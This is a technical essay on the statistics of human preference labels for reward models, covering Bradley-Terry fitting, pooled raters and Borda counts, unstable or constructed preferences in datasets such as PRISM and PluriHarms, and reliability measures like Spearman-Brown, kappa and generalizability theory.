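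The Gumbel version of the model also implies that the odds between two answers don't depend on which other answers are shown. In the standard counterexample, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The model predicts that a third will now drive, but in reality about half still would, and the rest would split between the two buses. A developer could test this with answers by showing raters A and B, then A, B and a light paraphrase of B. If A is chosen half the time at first and its share stays near half, instead of falling to a third as the model predicts, the raters are treating B and its paraphrase as one option. Pairwise labels alone can't reveal this. The assumption matters when developers collect rankings of several answers and some are near copies.

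Finally, the Bradley-Terry model places all answers on one dimension. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own choice rate, and the model describes all 45 rates with nine free numbers. That works if raters trade off accuracy, tone and length at a constant rate, but not if they use different attributes for different pairs. For example, a rater might pick the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the shorter one otherwise. Suppose answer A is the most accurate and the longest, C is the least accurate and the shortest, and B is in between on both. The rater could pick B over A and C over B for brevity, then A over C for accuracy. Each choice is sensible, but no set of three scores can reproduce all three choices.

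### One score for raters who disagree

In practice, developers pool labels from many people, and the usual likelihood drops the index that identifies the rater, as Raj (2026) notes in *PEBS*. The fit still produces one score per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

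The reason is short. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each answer must equal the number it actually had:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b) = \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who choose $a$ over $b$. The right side grows with $r_a$, so the answer with more wins must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal sampling of all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and share parameters across questions, so they follow the Borda ranking only approximately, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out.

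The Borda winner need not be the majority's choice. Return to the five raters in the medicine example and add an answer C, which is short and vague. Three raters rank the answers B, A, C, and the other two rank them A, C, B. (*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern, with colors for answers.) B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin. With two points for each first place and one for each second place, though, A has 7 points, B has 6 and C has 2. Fitting Bradley-Terry to these votes gives:

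| Pair | Raters who choose the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 100% | 82% |
| B over C | 60% | 78% |

When the raters compared only A and B, the model put B ahead by 0.41. After comparisons with C were added, it put A ahead by 0.31, although the raters' preferences between A and B had not changed. If the developer had collected very few comparisons with C, B would have stayed ahead. The ranking therefore depends partly on which pairs the developer collected.

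This result can be defended, because A is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five put B last. A developer might prefer the answer that nobody dislikes, but should choose a rule that favors it knowingly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every such training objective contains a rule for collective decisions, even if nobody chose it on purpose.

A reversal doesn't require disagreement between people either. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most votes on each pair favor the better answer. But A's advantages are hard to see, so it beats each of the others only 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because its advantage is obvious. The fitted scores therefore put B above A.

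Pooling choices also discards how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 10, including it adds 1.2 units on average but loses four comparisons in five. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. The loss in average utility is limited if each person's choices are noisy, because people then choose less consistently where they care less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that if raters pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 73% of the time, the best answer's average utility is at most 1.2 times that of the Borda winner. If they do so 99% of the time, the limit rises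 to about 5.5.

The same pooling occurs when raters follow different instructions. Half of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset record which answer was more helpful, and half record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, and the model trained on harmlessness did so 4% of the time. The combined model, whose score measured neither criterion, did so 25% of the time.

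A developer can't always find the groups afterwards, either. If half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't in general identify types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. Chawla and colleagues did fit several orderings to pairwise data. In human judgments about the runaway car, they found one group of choices (59%) that protected children and pregnant women, a second (26%) that protected people of high status, and a small third. They acknowledge that noise correlated across items could produce similar groups, and that no evidence besides the choices has confirmed the groups they found.

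### Why good fit is not validity

A reward model passes all these tests if its predictions match new votes, the log-odds around every cycle of comparisons sum to zero, and adding options doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. Passing would be evidence that the raters' choices follow one stable ordering. But it would not show what quality they ranked the answers by, since raters who preferred longer answers could produce the same fit.

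Scores that mix quality with something else can fit just as well. Xing shows that if a bias adds a fixed bonus to each answer, such as a bonus for a familiar format or for brevity, the bonus becomes part of the Bradley-Terry score and the model shows no misfit. In the medicine example, A might be 0.5 points better than B in quality, while B's confident tone adds 0.91 to its score. B then comes out 0.41 ahead and wins 60% of the votes, the same share it would win if tone had no effect and B were 0.41 points better in quality.

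Poor fit is just as hard to interpret, since scores can miss a little circular variation and still follow quality closely. Testing validity requires evidence from outside the choices, such as a known right answer or an edit that changes one property at a time. In the study by Chawla and colleagues, seven models ordered isotopes with known half-lives, and a single set of scores adequately described the orderings from three of them. The researchers suggest that models with little knowledge of half-lives consistently give one uninformative ranking, while models with partial knowledge switch between several.

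## Whether raters hold a stable preference at all

The choice models behind reward scores assume that a rater has a preference and reports it with some noise. A rater with no preference still has to pick an option, and her pick looks the same in the data as one that reflects a real preference. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly by asking people the same question twice or in two different ways and comparing the answers.

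### Answers without opinions

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) analyzed a national panel of Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these issues but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

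Low correlations could also mean that people had changed their minds. If everyone has a real opinion that slowly drifts, the correlation between two interviews should be lower over four years than over two. If instead 30% of people have a fixed opinion and the other 70% toss a coin at every interview, the correlation will be about 0.3 over either interval. Converse found little decline over time, and the answers to a question about the government's role in housing and electric power closely fitted the coin-tossing account. Unclear questions could also explain the low correlations, since someone with settled views may read a vague question differently each time.

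People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, as Ghafouri and colleagues note from later survey research, and the results change a lot once a survey offers "I don't know". Raters have no such option if their interface lacks a tie button.

### Preferences built on the spot

People can also have real reasons for an answer without having had a preference beforehand. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments with a total of 261 male undergraduates. They showed the participants pairs of bets in which one had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize, such as a 90% chance of $4 and a 25% chance of $16. The participants chose the bet they would rather play and later put a price on each bet separately. They often chose the bet with the better chance but put a higher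 price on the one with the larger prize.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to how people approach the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the prize and adjusts downward for the chance of losing. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and for both favorable bets and bets that lose money on average.

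In 1995 Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations stand out, rather than reporting a complete ranking they already have in mind. For example, more people choose a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate.

This matters for how developers collect labels. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They chose ratings over pairwise choices partly because ratings can be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. The conversion is arithmetically sound, but the bets show that the resulting ranking can differ from the one people would give if they chose directly. In the medicine example, a rater who sees the answers side by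 side may notice mainly that B is longer, while one who scores A alone may consider only whether it answers the question.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort preference labels into four types, according to how much they reveal about what a rater values:

| Type | Typical sign | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Large swings on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude or give less weight |
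| Constructed preference | Different answers to equivalent questions in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Scores that make no sense for the content, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the interface or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Similar answers across time and wording, though some are only partly formed | Use for training and preserve disagreement |

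A developer can test a rater's consistency by showing her the same item on another day, rewording it, swapping the order of the two answers, or checking whether she takes a similar position on related items. None of these tests would detect a rater who consistently interprets "helpful" in her own way.

A constructed preference, unlike a non-attitude, carries some information because it shows which considerations influenced the rater at that moment. The two can produce the same scores, so Ghafouri and colleagues tell them apart by content, asking whether a reasonable person could have any preference about the item.

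### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in existing data by finding pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

That figure includes legitimate differences in scoring as well as instability. In 70 of the 136 pairs, the prompts were identical but the model's answers were not, so a rater could reasonably have scored them differently. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, without explaining why there are so many more. PRISM raters see up to four models' answers to each opening message, so the larger pool may consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, a result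 that also appears to come from this pool. If so, it largely measures whether people can tell answers apart.

The strictest comparison used only cases where the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical, which left 44 pairs with differences of 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues coded each one for the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether criteria for judging the answer conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They then weighed these codes by judgment, without a fixed rule, and reached the following classification:

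- They classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a correct explanation of geocaching 89 and then 15.
- They classed 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from one rater, who might have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
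- They classed four (9%) as measurement artifacts. In one, the model simply repeated the user's message, and the rater gave it 47 once and 1 the other time.
- They classed one (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference. It concerned a model that agreed with a political statement about insurrection, and the scores were 63 and 85.

These percentages describe only inconsistent repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 pairs because their scores differed, and they acknowledge that the sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among preference labels in general. They also don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, the figure a developer would most want.

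The classification is partly circular as well. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes and cite this as evidence that their categories capture something real, but they had used the type of content to assign the categories. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, so the repeats offer little evidence about the judgments that worry them most.

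Features of the PRISM interface could explain some of the swings. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, the slider's starting position. Several published examples contain a 50, including one of the three scores for the reply to "Hello", so some apparent non-attitudes may come from sliders that raters never moved. Raters also scored answers side by side, and they might give the same greeting a higher score beside three poor replies than beside three good ones. From the second turn on, the screen showed two answers from one model, and a short reply such as "You're welcome!" could easily appear twice. Ghafouri and colleagues treat repeated replies as separate occasions but describe no step that removes duplicates from a single screen.

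### Wording and judgments of harm

The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to give a helpful answer to each of 150 prompts. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested for sensitivity to wording.

They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be equivalent requests in different words. Across these three pairs, 70.8% of raters' scores differed by 15 points or less, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% by more than 30. The results varied a great deal from pair to pair:

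| Equivalent pair | Mean scores | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The security pair is the best evidence of instability. Its two versions had almost the same mean score, yet more than a fifth of raters scored them over 30 points apart. The reactor pair is harder to interpret because raters as a group scored one version 15 points lower. That version asked how to "maximize reactor power output", which may have sounded like a legitimate goal, so raters may not have seen the two requests as equivalent. Hardly any raters thought the Goldman Sachs questions were harmful, so most scores were near zero and had little room to differ.

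In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to score higher, for instance because it asked for more graphic cruelty. In 31 of 392 pairs of ratings, that prompt instead scored more than 15 points lower. They treat these as likely non-attitudes but concede that some raters may have misread the scale. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which prompt was worse in the others. The 16.7% shows that large wording effects occur, but seven pairs are too few to support a general rate, and a different set of prompts could easily have given 5% or 25%.

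### Do inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistency affects decisions about what counts as harmful. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater $a$ and theme $t$:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of an equally large random set of } a\text{'s scores}}$$

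A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable judgments make the overall result more permissive.

The ratio is a doubtful measure of instability, though, because it compares scores for different prompts, which Li and colleagues deliberately wrote to range from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who gives 95 to every prompt that mentions self-harm will have a low ratio. A rater who reads more carefully, and gives 5 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods, will have a high ratio because she judges the request rather than its topic.

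The scale's upper limit also distorts the ratio. Suppose two raters rank ten prompts in the same order. The lenient one gives five mild prompts scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five severe prompts scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The strict one would add 30 points to each, but the scale stops at 100, so four of her five severe prompts get the maximum. For the severe theme, the ratio is 0.20 for the lenient rater and 0.03 for the strict one, even though they agree about the order. For the mild theme, it is 0.20 for the lenient rater and 0.33 for the strict one, so the net effect depends on how many themes have scores near the top.

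Dividing by each rater's own variance corrects for raters who use a narrow range throughout, but it does not remove this ceiling effect. Ghafouri and colleagues report no control for a rater's average score or number of scores at the limit. Carelessness is another possible confound. Random slider positions average 50, so if attentive raters average more than that, careless raters will look permissive even if their views are not.

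The practical consequences are smaller than the headline figures suggest. Filtering out inconsistent raters would move the overall mean rating by only about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues write that it shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the difference between the means of the consistent and inconsistent halves.

They also report that filtering changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To estimate this, they repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine the two, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. A developer would filter out the inconsistent raters, which changed 11.3% of verdicts.

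Some of those flips would probably happen with any smaller pool. Li and colleagues chose 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a few votes can change the majority. The simulation did not include a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would show how many flips are due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unknown whether filtering produces a better reward model.

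### Inattention and richer noise models

Inattention would be a simpler explanation for these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the content and wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues excluded the eight PluriHarms raters who failed an attention check, so everyone in the analysis had passed all three. But three checks in a task with a median length of 65 minutes will miss a rater who skims one prompt in ten, even if they catch one who never reads the prompts.

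The dependence of inconsistency on content is a better reply to the objection that raters were careless. When Ghafouri and colleagues modeled the inconsistency ratio, differences between harm themes accounted for about half of the variance their predictors left unexplained, and differences between raters for about a tenth. Age, education, politics and the other traits they tested predicted almost nothing. A few bad raters would be unlikely to produce this pattern. It is weaker evidence against occasional lapses by everyone, and themes may differ because some contain a wider range of prompts.

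Defenders of current methods can also argue that a better statistical model would solve the problem, for example by giving each rater her own noise level and each item its own difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such models but object that the four types of response need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude, reword the question behind a constructed preference, and repair a faulty interface, but can't tell from a single noise parameter which remedy is needed. They add that the inconsistency is skewed toward permissive judgments, and ordinary noise models handle such skew badly.

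The point about treatment is sound, but the point about permissiveness isn't, because a model could include a term for each rater's severity and let it correlate with her noise level. The richer models lack data, since no model can estimate how noisy a rater is on an item from her single label for it.

### The same pairs three days later

Direct retests of preference labels are rare. One comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like assistants to use memories about them. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one that used personal memories and one that did not. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

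| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people failed to repeat about a third of their choices, even though they were judging answers to their own real questions, which ought to favor stable preferences. Some of the failures may have been moves to "about the same", which counts as a change. The sample is small, and judgments from the same person aren't independent. Even if they were, the plausible range for the overall repeat rate would be about 57% to 78%. The difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17), and the result for slight preferences is consistent with random choice.

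We can't tell from the 68% match between two sessions whether the raters had preferences. If we ignore ties, raters would match that often if they had a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. They would also match that often if they had a weak preference on every pair and chose the preferred answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A third session wouldn't help, because in both cases all three choices would match 52% of the time. With four sessions, all the choices would match 44% of the time in the first case and 41% in the second, and a developer would need thousands of pairs to detect so small a difference.

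Having raters repeat the same comparison more times is therefore a poor way to separate non-attitudes from weak preferences. Researchers would learn more by offering a tie button, or by making one answer clearly worse and checking whether raters then favor the other.

The researchers responded to the retest by evaluating their reward model only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better. This left 291 of the 673 judgments that favored one answer. The model predicted 72.8% of them correctly, close to the rate at which people repeated such judgments. But this test leaves out the close calls, which may make up most comparisons once an assistant's answers are generally good.

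Retesting raters can be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling job. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to estimate the consistency of a dataset but not of a person. A rater who makes the same binary choice on 14 of 20 repeated items could have a long-run consistency rate from about 48% to 85%, so she might be fairly reliable or might be guessing.

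### When working conditions shift the preference

A rater can also be consistent within a given state of mind and choose differently in another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material may change what raters reward. They write the chance of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ as dependent on the rater's state $s$:

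$$p_s(y \text{ over } y') = \sigma\big(r(x, y \mid s) - r(x, y' \mid s)\big)$$

A reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in which raters worked. If states vary independently and their effects balance out, they act like extra noise, and collecting more labels will reduce its effect. If one state is common and always shifts labels in the same direction, more labels will only give a more precise estimate of a biased average.

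Suppose a rested rater puts answer A 1 point ahead of answer B and chooses it 73% of the time, while an exhausted rater puts it half a point behind and chooses it 38% of the time. With equal numbers of rested and exhausted raters, A wins 55% of comparisons. If 80% are exhausted, A wins only 45%, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Two raters picked at random would agree about half the time in either case, so measuring agreement would not reveal the shift. A retest under the same conditions would also miss it, because raters exhausted both times would tend to repeat their choices.

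This hypothesis has no direct evidence so far. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from those who compare ordinary answers. The effect might carry over if vendors move workers between the two kinds of task. Preference datasets often include timestamps but usually omit hours worked, breaks, workload and what the rater saw earlier.

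Because outsiders can't get those records, the proposed audit examines the answers of publicly available models for signs such as unusually early and intense emotional validation. This evidence is indirect, since a model could acquire such a style in many other ways. A data vendor could run a much better test by showing the same pairs to the same raters at the start and end of a shift, with the order varied at random between raters.

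## How much of a label is error: classical test theory

Retests show that raters' choices vary, but not how much this variation matters for a reward model's measured accuracy. Classical test theory starts by splitting each recorded score $X$ into a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score still includes any bias that repeats. The error averages zero and doesn't correlate with the true score, which means that their variances add up to the variance of the recorded scores. Reliability is the true score's share of that total:

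$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Suppose raters score a thousand answers from 0 to 10, and the scores have a variance of 5. If differences between the answers account for 2 of that variance and error accounts for 3, the reliability of one rating is 2/5, or 0.40. A typical error is then about 1.7 points, while a typical answer's true score is about 1.4 points from the average.

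Nobody observes $T$, but it is the same for two raters who score the same answers. If their errors are unrelated, their ratings correlate only because of the true scores, so the correlation between the two raters' scores equals the reliability of a single rater's scores.

### Averaging over raters

Averaging the ratings of $k$ raters keeps the true score and divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the average follows from the Spearman-Brown formula:

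$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.40, five raters reach 2.0/2.6, or 0.77. Getting to 0.90 takes 14.

Some judgments are much less reliable. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared texts by language models on qualities such as empathy and narrative complexity. A single reader's judgment had an average reliability of 0.08, and the average of seven readers' judgments had a reliability of 0.33. Using the formula with a single-reader reliability of 0.08, we would need 46 readers to reach 0.80.

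The formula works only if the raters' errors are independent. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that showing an LLM judge each pair in both orders cancels a preference for the first answer, but a preference for longer answers remains however many times the judge is called. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten LLM judges on 1,133 pairs from RewardBench. Together, the ten supplied about as much evidence as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.5, independent judges. With the same correlation, a thousand judges would supply less evidence than five independent ones.

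### Correlations that look too weak

Error also hides real relationships. If two underlying quantities have a correlation of $r_{\text{true}}$, and their measures have reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Suppose the true correlation between a reward model's scores and raters' judgments is 0.80. If the scores have a reliability of 0.90 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.40, a developer would observe a correlation of 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.40), or 0.48. Averaging the ratings of five raters would raise the observed correlation to 0.67 without any change to the reward model.

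The correction for attenuation undoes this shrinkage by dividing the observed correlation by the square root. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that the correction assumes independent errors and widens the uncertainty when reliabilities are low. In the example, it would turn a margin of ±0.10 around 0.48 into a range from 0.63 to 0.97.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) provides an extreme real case. It compares LLM judges with American workers who rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations, with one rating per answer. Lyu and Thompson split the ratings in half, and the two sets of occupation averages correlated at only 0.049, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.093. Even a judge whose scores matched every occupation's true average would be expected to correlate at only about 0.30 with the recorded averages.

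Noise doesn't explain every discrepancy, though. Errors that average zero weaken correlations but don't shift the mean, and all 33 judge configurations that Lyu and Thompson tested had a mean score different from the workers' mean, with 29 scoring lower.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Most preference labels are binary, and developers usually report a reward model's accuracy, not a correlation. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each of two raters picks it with probability $p$. Their errors are independent, and they are equally accurate on every pair. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

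$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) calls this the classical noisy-annotator setting. If the raters agree on 73% of pairs, each picks the better answer about 84% of the time.

That agreement rate is realistic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, labelers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs in one evaluation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a rate of 72.6% among labelers who judged answers to instructions.

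A reward model that always identified the better answer would therefore score only 84% against one such rater's labels. A model that was right on a share $q$ of pairs would score

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) \approx 0.16 + 0.68q$$

so raising its real accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise its measured accuracy from 70% to 77%. If the reference labels came from a majority of three raters, the ceiling would rise to 93%.

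This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead raters always choose correctly on 46% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They still agree 73% of the time, but now no model can be expected to score above 73%, and majority voting doesn't help. As long as raters do no worse than chance on any pair, 73% agreement is compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%, depending on the mix of easy and hard pairs.

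Extra votes can help distinguish these cases. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. The majority would have reached about 78% if all pairs were equally hard and everyone were equally accurate. It would have stayed at 72% if labelers were certain to agree with researchers on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. Many of the disagreements were therefore probably errors that more votes could correct, although the comparison used only pairs that several people had labeled.

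Some published "human ceilings" measure something else. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs with five raters per pair, gives a ceiling of 0.741. This is the average share of raters who sided with the majority, counting each rater's own vote. Five raters choosing at random would score 0.69 by the same method. A model could also exceed the ceiling, since one that always picked the majority's choice would score 100% against the majority label.

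### When raters share a mistake

Agreement can put an upper limit on accuracy but not a lower one. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that the average accuracy of a large group of raters can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate. If the raters agree on 73% of pairs, their average accuracy is at most 85%. They allow for correlated errors and assume only that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right.

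Suppose that in 20% of pairs the worse answer is longer and more confidently worded, and every rater picks it. On the other 80%, the raters are independent and 84% accurate, as before. Their agreement rises from 73% to 78%, while their accuracy falls from 84% to 67%. A developer who applied the formula for independent raters would conclude that accuracy had risen to 88%.

The effect on a benchmark is worse. A reward model that picked the better answer in every pair would score 67% against one rater's labels, while a model that had learned the raters' mistake but was otherwise perfect would score 87%. Xu and colleagues offer a way to show that a model is more accurate than people, but it assumes that when the reference label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the error. A reward model trained on labels with the same bias could easily violate that assumption.

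High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, as the SummEval ratings show. Experts and crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. For coherence, the average of three experts had a reliability of 0.79, and the average of five crowdworkers had a reliability of 0.83. Yet Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a correlation of only 0.04 between the two averages. Correcting for attenuation raises it to 0.05, so noise within the panels can't explain the low correlation. An LLM judge's coherence scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' scores and 0.03 with the crowdworkers'.

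The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which news article a summary came from but hardly at all on which system wrote it, so they would be a poor guide to the best system however many crowdworkers a developer hired. This doesn't prove that the experts were right. The experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which probably raised their agreement and breaks the assumption of independent errors. Narayanan could not determine whether the panels differed because of the people or the procedure.

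### Three ways to report consistency

Percent agreement can be high because one label is common. For *BAIT* (2026), two annotators looked for signs of several cognitive biases in 50 news articles. One found cues for the bandwagon effect in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50 articles (90%), but only one of those 45 was an article where both found cues.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by marking articles at random at their own rates:

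$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance agreement here is 87%, so kappa is 0.23. Preference pairs shown in random order have a chance agreement of about 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

Reliability compares error with the real differences between the things people rate. When each option wins half the time, the correlation between two interchangeable raters' binary labels equals kappa, so a single label in this example also has a reliability of 0.46. For numerical ratings, correlation and chance-corrected agreement can differ. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three people rated how well emojis captured the emotion of a sentence. One rater averaged 4.35 out of 5 and another averaged 2.86. Correlations between raters, which ignore such differences in severity, were 0.17 or 0.18, but Krippendorff's alpha, which penalizes them and corrects for chance,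 was 0.014.

### Deciding whether to buy raters or prompts

Classical test theory combines all error into one term, but developers pay separately for prompts, answers, raters and repeat sessions. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, assigns a separate variance to each of these sources of error. The designer first decides what the scores should distinguish.

Suppose the aim is to rank several assistants by comparing each one's answers with those of a fixed baseline. An assistant may suit some prompts better than others, and a particular answer pair may flatter it. Raters may also favor different assistants, or change their minds by the next session. The reliability of the ranking is then

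$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sa}^2}{n_p n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{so}^2}{n_o} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_p n_a n_r n_o}}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the real variance between assistants. The terms with $sp$, $sa$, $sr$ and $so$ measure how much an assistant's result shifts with the prompt, answer pair, rater and occasion, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining error. The design has $n_p$ prompts, $n_a$ answer pairs per prompt, $n_r$ raters and $n_o$ occasions.

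A study can reduce the rater term only by adding raters and the prompt term only by adding prompts. Consider two invented studies with one answer pair per prompt and one occasion, where the variance between assistants is 1 and the remaining error is 60. In study A, raters differ more about which assistant is best ($\sigma_{sr}^2$ = 1.5, $\sigma_{sp}^2$ = 20). In study B, which assistant is best depends more on the prompt ($\sigma_{sr}^2$ = 0.3, $\sigma_{sp}^2$ = 60).

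| Design | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 3 raters | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 200 prompts, 3 raters | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 100 prompts, 6 raters | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Both studies start with the same reliability, and doubling the number of raters requires as many ratings as doubling the number of prompts, but A should add raters and B should add prompts.

The emoji study resembles A. All three raters scored eight language models on the same 290 sentences. Sadab and Sakhawat found significant differences between 19 of 28 pairs of models when they treated the raters as fixed, but none when they treated them as a sample of possible raters. They estimated $G$ at 0.336 and concluded that 27 raters would raise it to 0.80, but that no number of sentences would do so with only three raters.

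Even 27 raters may be too few. The models' scores varied less than would be expected if the only source of variation were the raters' disagreements about the models, so the standard estimate of real variance between models is zero. On that estimate, the study gives no evidence that any number of raters would produce a reliable ranking.

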